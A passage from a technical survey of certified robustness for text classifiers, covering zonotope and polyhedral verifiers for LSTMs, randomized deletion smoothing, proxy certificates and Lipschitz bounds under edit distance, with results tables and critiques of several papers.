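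A zonotope can include values that the activation function never takes. If the input to tanh lies in [0, 2], for example, the two parallel lines that fit the curve most closely have a slope of 0.48, and the upper line reaches 1.25 at the right-hand end, although tanh is always below 1. An ordinary interval would give [0, 0.96]. RNN-Guard keeps both a zonotope for the dependencies and a box for the range, and uses their intersection, which the team calls InterZono.

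On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, InterZono certified 14.8% of the test set for an LSTM with 32 hidden units, compared with 6.8% for plain zonotopes in the same running time. On longer reviews from Yelp, InterZono certified 27.4%, compared with 15.7% for plain zonotopes, and took about a fifth longer. For gated recurrent units, the gain was at most about one percentage point.

The team's claim that RNN-Guard is the first certified defence against changes to many frames is too strong. Jia and colleagues' boxes had already allowed every word in a review to change, and Du and colleagues also report a test in which all frames change. The team also says in its slides that POPQORN cannot handle this case, but POPQORN's bound has a separate term for every frame, and a verifier from 2026 adds up these terms to cover changes at every step.

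For the LSTM with 32 units, training on the InterZono bounds raised certified accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 0.4% to 65.3% under noise of up to 0.03 in every coordinate of every word's embedding. Accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 75.2% to 73.9%. But one pass through the training data took 58 minutes instead of 9 seconds, and on Yelp, a single pass for an LSTM with 64 units took more than 14 hours. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, interval training took only two to four times as long as ordinary training. Zhang, Du and colleagues compare their method with five others, but none is plain interval training, so it is unclear how much the extra training time improves on it.

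### Truncated prisms

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, returned to the choice of planes. The two planes and the four vertical sides of the rectangle form a box with a sloping top and bottom, which they call a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at its centre. Their verifier, DeepPrism, minimises

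$$\alpha \cdot \text{height} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{sum},$$

where "height" is that central distance and "sum" adds up how far the corners of each plane deviate from its centre. The second part stands in for the surface area and penalises steep planes. After trying values in steps of 0.001, they set α to 0.674.

Lin and colleagues argue that PROVER loses accuracy because it chooses the two planes separately. This explanation is doubtful, since their own objective splits into one part for the upper plane and one for the lower, so optimising the planes together gives the same result as optimising each alone. The volume is not a new criterion either. The surface is fixed, so minimising a plane's average distance from it amounts to minimising the distance at the centre, and they note that the two agree as the number of sampled points grows. Their preference for flatter planes is new. In the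 example with x and y in [−1, 1], their formula would replace the upper plane 0.08x + 0.3y + 0.177 with roughly 0.18x + 0.18y + 0.205. This plane is slightly higher at the centre, but its steepest slope is smaller, so it passes on less of the uncertainty in y.

DeepPrism did much better than PROVER on MNIST. The table shows how many of 100 images each verifier certified when every pixel could change by up to 0.012. All the LSTMs have 32 hidden units per layer.

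| Frames | Layers | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

DeepPrism took about a fifth longer than PROVER in these tests. Both used a single pair of planes for each product.

The advantage was smaller on other data. On Rotten Tomatoes, with noise in the word embeddings, DeepPrism certified 84 reviews against PROVER's 77 at ε = 0.05, and 28 against 27 at ε = 0.09. On spoken commands it was never more than two points ahead. (The paper's comparison with RNN-Guard on film reviews is not usable, because the first five accuracies are identical to those for a dataset of spoken digits, which suggests a copying error.)

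DeepPrism can also divide the rectangle into parts, fit more planes to them and average the planes as PROVER does. At ε = 0.07, this raised the number of certified film reviews from 59 to 78 with four parts, which took about four times as long, and to 88 with sixteen, which took about ten times as long. Averaging largely removed the differences between DeepPrism's planes and PROVER's, so the initial choice of planes seems to matter little given enough computing time.

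### Splitting intervals instead of loosening them

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) start from POPQORN's bounds and refine them only when they fail to certify an input. They pick one coordinate of the hidden state at one time step. If the interval for its value before the activation function includes both negative and positive numbers, they split the interval and verify each part separately. They certify the input if both parts are verified.

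ReLU is a straight line on each side of zero, so splitting there removes the relaxation error for that coordinate. Sigmoid and tanh have no such point, so for LSTMs the chosen split point minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounds.

In the paper's illustration, the right label's score is at least 0.18 and the highest score of any wrong label is at most 0.21, so certification fails. After one split, the right label's lower bound exceeds the wrong labels' upper bound in both branches (0.23 against 0.19, and 0.27 against 0.17), so the input is certified.

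Each coordinate split doubles the number of cases, so Lin and Hong limit which coordinates they split. They use gradients to estimate how much each coordinate contributes to the correct label's score and keep the top five candidates. They split the earliest of these first, because an early split tightens the bounds at all later steps, and allow at most 31 splits.

The experiments covered plain recurrent networks on images and pen strokes, and small LSTMs on MNIST, using the first 50 examples of each dataset. The input at every time step could move by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. Each test raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the original bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could certify that same ε. A success shows that the certified radius grew by at least one step, but not by how much. The examples included some that the network misclassifies, so a certificate guarantees only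 that the predicted label stays the same, even if it is wrong.

For LSTMs that read the image in two steps, splitting recovered 112 of the 176 failed certificates across the four network sizes. With seven steps, it recovered 42 of 200. Each further step adds errors from the gates, while the number of splits stays the same. Splitting always increased the running time, more for tanh than for ReLU, because the verifier has to recompute the curved bounds in every branch.

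### Length remains a problem

Seven time steps is very short for text. *STR-Cert* (2024) applies PROVER's bounds to longer sequences, in the LSTM layers of networks that read words in photographs. Its certificates cover small changes to all the pixels. The certified share dropped markedly for the LSTM-based models when the predicted text was longer than nine characters.

The LSTM models also took longer to certify. *STR-Cert* averaged 49 seconds per image for the model with one LSTM layer and 92 seconds for the model with two, but 14 seconds for a vision transformer, even though the transformer had more parameters (about 700,000 against 500,000). Precision fell more for the LSTM models as the perturbation grew. On IIIT5K, one of the six test sets, *STR-Cert* certified 98.5%, 91.0% and 97.5% of correctly read images for the three models, in the same order, at the smallest perturbation. When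 the perturbation was five times as large, the figures were 48.5%, 39.0% and 57.5%.

### From numeric noise to edited strings

All these certificates cover small numerical changes to inputs of fixed length, which correspond only loosely to text edits. For example, a certificate for noise of up to 0.03 in each coordinate covers a synonym only if every coordinate of its embedding is within 0.03 of the original word's.

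Substitutions would be fairly easy to add. A zonotope can represent a synonym box exactly, with one noise term per coordinate, and polyhedral bounds can start from any box. Du and colleagues list word substitution among the extensions they had in mind for Cert-RNN.

Deletions and insertions are harder because they change the number of steps. One could run a verifier such as PROVER once for every choice of words to delete or duplicate, but as with intervals, the number of runs would grow too quickly with the budget.

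### Could ARC use tighter shapes?

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni pointed out in 2021 that ARC's recurrence would also work with zonotopes, given a sound version of the LSTM cell and a sound join. Cert-RNN and RNN-Guard provide such a cell. None of the verifiers in this section provides the join, because a fixed-length input leaves only one set of states to carry forward. Lin and Hong's verifier does split into branches, but it never merges them.

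A good join could preserve precision that ARC's box loses. In the earlier example with the states (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), the box allows the coordinates to sum to anything between 0.2 and 1.8, although the true sum is always 1. The zonotope (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.4, 0.4)·η contains both states, and its coordinates always sum to 1.

The same idea works for two zonotopes with centres α₀ and β₀ and the same p noise terms. Their union lies within

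$$\frac{\alpha_0 + \beta_0}{2} + \frac{\alpha_0 - \beta_0}{2}\, \nu_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{\alpha_i + \beta_i}{2}\, \eta_i + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{\alpha_i - \beta_i}{2}\, \nu_i,$$

where the ν's are new noise terms. Setting ν₀ = 1 and every other ν_i = η_i gives the first zonotope, and reversing all these signs gives the second. The formula is simple to evaluate, but the result has 2p + 1 noise terms. ARC joins states after every word, so a zonotope that starts with a single term could have about two million after twenty joins, before counting those that the cell adds.

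A practical verifier would have to keep merging small noise terms into a box, and each merger discards some of the dependencies that justified using zonotopes. At the other extreme, it could join the ranges of each coordinate separately, which takes little computation but gives ARC's original box for the two states above. The open problem is to find a representation between these extremes that stays small over a whole sentence and keeps the dependencies that matter to the final scores.

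Polyhedral bounds are hard to use with ARC for a different reason. PROVER traces a bound back through one fixed chain of updates. In ARC, a merged state has several possible predecessors, each reached by a different edit, so the backward pass would split at every merger. If the verifier kept a separate linear bound for each path, it would again need one bound per string. To avoid this, it would need a single pair of planes that encloses several surfaces, which may be much looser than a separate pair for each.

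RNN-Guard's combination of a zonotope and a box looks like the safest starting point. The verifier could join the two parts separately, and the box part should keep the result at least as tight as ARC's present bounds, even if the join of the zonotopes is crude. Computing time would still be a problem for training. ARC repeats its calculation for every combination of remaining edits, so two rules with budgets of two require nine calculations, and RNN-Guard's training was already about 370 times slower than ordinary training on short reviews.

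None of the verifiers described here combines ARC's recurrence with a shape tighter than intervals. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni were still proposing zonotopes as an improvement to their transformer version in 2024. Someone may have built such a verifier since, but it should be tested separately on ordinarily trained and ARC-trained networks. For deletions with synonyms, perfect bounds would raise the certified accuracy of the ordinarily trained LSTM by 64.3 points, from 4.6% to 68.9%, but would add only 4.5 points for the ARC-trained one, whose training had already adapted it to intervals. Tighter shapes would therefore be most useful for certifying networks trained without a verifier in mind.

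## 2020–2026: Certificates from sampling and from Lipschitz constants

ARC and the verifiers with tighter shapes follow sets of states through the network, so their bounds depend on its architecture and loosen from step to step. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by treating the network as a black box and taking a vote over its predictions on many randomly altered copies of the text. Lipschitz methods still bound the network layer by layer, but they calculate how far a single edit can move its label scores instead of following sets of states.

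### A vote over altered copies

A smoothed classifier outputs the label that the network is most likely to assign to a randomly altered copy of the input x. A smoothing certificate applies to this output, not to a single run of the network. If two similar texts usually produce the same altered copies, the probability of each label must be nearly the same for both, whatever the network computes.

SAFER, the sampling method of 2020, applies this idea to synonyms by replacing every word with a random member of a set of similar words. Suppose an attacker changes "film" to "movie", and each word has a set of five, with four members in common. The random choices for the two words can then be paired so that they agree with probability 0.8. If the attacker changes two words with this overlap, the whole copies agree with probability 0.64, so the vote can move by at most 0.36. With two labels, a vote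 above 0.86 therefore certifies the text. If a word and its replacement have the same set, the substitution does not affect the vote.

SAFER covers only substitutions because its copies have as many words as the original.

### Deleting words at random

The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) between two strings is the smallest number of single-symbol deletions, insertions and substitutions that turns one into the other. If each word is a symbol, the distance between "the film is good" and "film is very good" is two. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023; not the group behind the 2019 simplex bounds) certifies a classifier on every string within a given edit distance of the input. Its random alteration only deletes symbols, each independently with probability p, and the base classifier labels what is left.

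Deletion covers all three kinds of edit because the original and edited texts become identical once the edited words are deleted. Suppose the edits remove or replace *a* words of x and put *b* new words into the edited text x̄. Let μ be the probability that the base classifier gives a random copy of x the label y, and let v be the same probability for copies that have lost all the affected words. Without those words, x and x̄ are identical, so v is the same for both.

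A copy of x loses all a affected words with probability pᵃ. In the remaining cases the label might always be y, so

$$\mu \le p^a v + (1 - p^a).$$

A copy of x̄ loses all b new words with probability pᵇ, and in the remaining cases the label might never be y. The vote for y on x̄ is therefore at least pᵇv. Putting the two together gives

$$\text{vote on } \bar{x} \;\ge\; p^{\,b-a}\,\big(\mu - 1 + p^{a}\big).$$

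The table applies this to three edits of one kind, when the deletion probability is 0.9 and there are two labels.

| Edits to x | a | b | Lowest possible vote on x̄ | Certified if μ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three substitutions | 3 | 3 | μ − 0.271 | 0.771 |
| Three insertions | 0 | 3 | 0.729 μ | 0.686 |
| Three deletions | 3 | 0 | (μ − 0.271) / 0.729 | 0.636 |

Substitutions weaken the guarantee most because each affects a word in both texts. Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of r edits gives a bound lower than that for r substitutions. The certificate for substitutions therefore also holds for arbitrary edits, and r edits lower the vote by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.9, three edits lower it by at most 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

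Their separate formulas for insertions and deletions need some care, because they count the edits that turn x̄ into x. This is the right direction if x is a text that has just arrived and may already contain an attacker's edits. For future attacks on a clean x, as in ARC, the two formulas change places. With μ = 0.65 and p = 0.9, the formula labelled "insertion" gives a radius of three, but x is certified against only two insertions by a future attacker. The formula for arbitrary edits is the same in both directions. (One line of the proof in the appendix has a minus sign before the final power of p, where the theorem correctly has a plus. With the minus sign, the bound would never be positive.)

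### Estimating the vote

A text of n words has 2ⁿ possible sets of deletions, so nobody can compute μ exactly for an ordinary sentence. The usual procedure is to label one batch of random copies to find the winning label, then a second batch to calculate a lower confidence bound on that label's share. If 3,200 of 4,000 copies receive the winning label, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.79, which still certifies three edits at a deletion rate of 90%. The certificate is statistical because an unlucky sample can make the bound too high.

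The deletion rate p also limits the radius. Even a unanimous vote can certify r edits only if 1 − pʳ is at most a half, which allows three edits at a rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. A larger radius therefore requires a classifier that works on very little of the text.

Huang and colleagues took a malware-detection network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs and smoothed it by deleting 99.5% of those bytes. The smoothed network still classified 96.5% of one test set correctly, compared with 98.9% for the unsmoothed network. Its median certified radius was 137 bytes, close to the maximum of 138 at that deletion rate but only about 0.06% of the file.

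*CERT-ED* adapts RS-Del to text classification with any number of labels. RS-Del requires the winning label to keep half the vote after the edits, whereas CERT-ED only requires it to stay ahead of the runner-up. Each edit can raise the runner-up's share as well as lower the winner's, so certifying r edits at deletion rate p requires a lead of at least 2(1 − pʳ). Suppose the winning label has 65% of the vote, the runner-up has 5%, and several others share the rest. At a deletion rate of 90%, RS-Del certifies one edit and CERT-ED certifies three.

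The base classifier in these tests was RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer, fine-tuned on texts with random deletions. For each input, the prediction used 1,000 copies with random deletions, and the radius used 4,000. The table shows the best of three deletion rates for each dataset. The last two datasets are for detecting unreliable news.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Ceiling |
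|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

IMDB and SpamAssassin texts have almost the same average length, but deletion smoothing gives very different results on them. A random tenth of a spam message apparently still looks like spam in most cases, while the verdict of a film review can depend on a few words, such as "not". Deletion smoothing is therefore weakest on sentiment, the task on which Zhang and colleagues tested ARC.

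Smoothing also made the classifier harder to attack beyond the certified radius. On a sample of IMDB reviews, TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, reduced accuracy to 8.0% for the unsmoothed model and 54.0% for the smoothed one. Under an attack that inserts words, CERT-ED's accuracy was 71.1%, while RanMASK, which masks words instead of deleting them, reached 81.9%. RanMASK's certificates cover only substitutions, so a certificate's scope is a poor guide to its model's accuracy under attack.

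### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed rate of 90% leaves 100 words of a 1,000-word text but only two of a 20-word one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore increase the rate with the length of the text:

$$\text{rate}(x) = \max\Big(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\Big),$$

where |x| is the number of words. Above the minimum rate, about k words survive on average, however long the text is. With k = 23, the rate is 90% for 230 words and 97.7% for 1,000. For the longer text, this raises the ceiling on substitutions from six to 29. AdaptDel does nothing for short texts, because the minimum rate stops them from keeping a larger share of their words.

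The proof is harder than for a fixed rate because an insertion or deletion changes the length and hence the rate, so the same surviving words can have different probabilities under x and x̄. The ratio of these probabilities depends on how many words survive. The bound is computed for the worst case, in which the copies given the right label lose the most probability. Finding this case is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by value and weight. The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence (the longest sequence of words that appears in both, in order). The verifier can therefore check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions for radius one, then two, and so on, without listing any edited texts.

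A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches on training data for the best number of surviving words in each group.

On four datasets, the two versions increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average over earlier methods and lost at most two points of accuracy. They also increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This amounts to only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,265 words and texts of a few hundred words, each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by several million. The gains were largest for long texts, and results were mixed for the shorter half of the Yelp reviews.

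### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Smoothing needs thousands of network runs per input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of these runs with a quick test they call a proxy certificate. An input passes a simple proxy if the network's highest score on it exceeds a threshold λ. On its own, passing does not prove robustness, since a network can be confident in a prediction that a small change to the input would alter.

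They therefore choose λ using a calibration set, a sample of unlabelled inputs like those expected in use. In one version, they run the computationally demanding certificate on this set and check how often the proxy approves an input that the certificate rejects. They then choose λ so that, for at most, say, 5% of future inputs, the proxy approves an altered input whose prediction has flipped.

The calibration inputs are clean, but future inputs may contain an attacker's changes. To allow for this, Zargarbashi and colleagues add random noise to the inputs and use a smoothing bound to set a stricter limit on the rate of false approvals for clean inputs. For the noise and attack size in their main image test, one version of the method lowers this limit from 5% to about 2.7%. With 999 calibration images, the proxy could then make at most 26 false approvals instead of 49.

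In that test, on ImageNet photographs, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of the images with 2,000 network runs each. The proxy certified 56.1% with 51 runs each, 50 for the vote that chose the label and one for the certificate. Its error rate was 2.3%. When the ordinary smoothing certificate also checked every image that the proxy rejected, the certified share rose to 72.4%, but the average number of runs per image rose to 829.

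The method gains this speed by giving up the guarantee for individual inputs. Any approved input may be a false approval, and false approvals may be concentrated in one class or one group of users. The remaining guarantee assumes that clean inputs resemble the calibration set. A spammer can break that assumption by writing new messages instead of altering typical ones.

The image results may not carry over to text. Under RS-Del's bound, substituting one word can change any probability by up to ten percentage points at a deletion rate of 90%, which exceeds the 5% allowance. A proxy based on this kind of noise would need a much higher deletion rate or a larger allowance.

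### A bound on the change per edit

LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, needs no sampling. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted label minus that of a rival. The method computes a number G, a Lipschitz constant, such that one edit changes g by at most G. The prediction then beats this rival on every string within

$$\left\lfloor \frac{g(x)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

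edits, and the certified radius is the smallest such number over all rivals. If the lead is 2.3 and G is 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.3.

The method finds G by bounding each layer separately and multiplying the bounds. Between layers, the text is a sequence of vectors, so the method needs an edit distance for such sequences. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them to the edit distance, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm. Shifting the rest of the sequence by one place adds nothing, so insertions and deletions cause no special difficulty.

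One edited character changes the embedding layer's output by at most the largest norm of any embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small window of neighbouring vectors, so an edit affects only the outputs whose windows contain it. The layer can multiply this change by at most the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in the window. The classifier adds up the outputs over all positions, and the last factor in the bound is the norm of the difference between the two labels' final weights.

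The product is a valid bound but often a loose one, because the edit that one layer amplifies most may not be the one that the next layer amplifies most. Training divides each layer's output by the layer's constant so that G never exceeds 1.

The proof covers convolutional networks with ReLU, and the main tests used a single convolutional layer over characters. It does not cover transformers, whose Lipschitz constant has no upper limit, or recurrent networks. In an LSTM, one edit affects every later state, so a similar product would need a factor for every step. Even a factor of 1.1 per step would compound to about 117 over 50 characters.

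The next table gives results for the norm that certified the most texts at one edit. The Fake-News results cover only 50 articles.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unedited text | Exhaustive, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

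Computing a certificate took between 2 and 14 milliseconds, while trying every edit took between 2 seconds and 16 minutes. At one edit, the method is faster but certifies fewer texts than exhaustive search, which also gives a proof. Its main advantage starts at two edits, where exhaustive search did not finish.

The constraint on G greatly reduces accuracy. In a separate test on SST2, the same kind of network reached 86% to 89% accuracy after ordinary training, but LipsLev could certify nothing. With the constraint, accuracy was 63% to 67%, while always giving the same answer would have scored 55.7%.

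### Comparison with ARC

| Method | Guarantee | Certified model | Edits covered | Cost of a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Deterministic | The LSTM itself | User-defined rules with budgets | One interval calculation; about 0.2 seconds for a short sentence and three synonyms |
| SAFER | Statistical, for each input | Vote of any classifier | Synonym substitutions | Thousands of runs |
| CERT-ED, AdaptDel | Statistical, for each input | Vote of any classifier | Any r word edits | 5,000 runs, including the prediction |
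| Proxy certificates | On average over inputs | Depends on how the label is chosen | Depends on the noise | One run after the label is known |
| LipsLev | Deterministic | The convolutional network itself | Any r character edits | One run |

The difference between deterministic and statistical guarantees probably matters least in practice. At 95% confidence, each certificate has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, and more samples can make this chance negligible. ARC's guarantee has no sampling error, but it depends on correct code and, like LipsLev's, doesn't account for rounding errors.

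The more important difference is which model receives the certificate. Smoothing certifies a vote over many runs of a base classifier, so the deployed system needs those runs for every prediction, even when no certificate is required. ARC certifies the LSTM itself, which still runs once per prediction. But smoothing works with large pre-trained transformers, while ARC works with small recurrent and tree-structured networks. CERT-ED's 88.3% on IMDB comes from a far stronger base classifier than any that Zhang and colleagues certified with ARC.

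### When an edit-distance certificate covers a specification

An edit-distance certificate covers every word in the vocabulary at every position, including changes that reverse the meaning. In Huang and colleagues' example, "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" are one substitution apart. A sentiment classifier that labels the first sentence correctly with a certified radius of one must mislabel the second, so the ideal classifier would have a radius of zero here. A specification in ARC's language can allow "He loves cat" and exclude "He hates cat".

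A large enough radius does cover a specification with finite budgets. Suppose rule k may apply δ_k times, and each use changes the text by at most c_k edits. Every string that the specification allows is then within

$$R = \sum_k \delta_k\, c_k$$

edits of the original, so a certificate of radius R covers them all. Deleting a stop word, duplicating a word or replacing it with a one-word synonym costs one edit, and swapping two neighbouring words costs two. For up to two deletions and two synonyms, one of the specifications that Zhang and colleagues used, R is 4. CERT-ED's median radius is large enough for this on SpamAssassin but not on IMDB. If an adversary may replace every word, as in the experiments of Jia and colleagues, R is the length of the text, and no practical radius is enough.

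Random deletion is a particular problem for short sentences. Certifying four arbitrary edits requires a deletion rate of at least 84.1%, which leaves about three words of a twenty-word sentence. Few classifiers could judge the sentiment of an SST2 sentence from three words.

The smoothing bound can, however, use the number of edits of each kind that the specification allows. Two deletions and two substitutions affect four words of the original and add two new ones, so a = 4 and b = 2. At a deletion rate of 90%, the earlier formula certifies a two-label classifier on this specification if its vote exceeds 0.749, whereas four arbitrary edits require 0.844. The bound cannot use the restrictions that only stop words may be deleted and that every new word must be a synonym.
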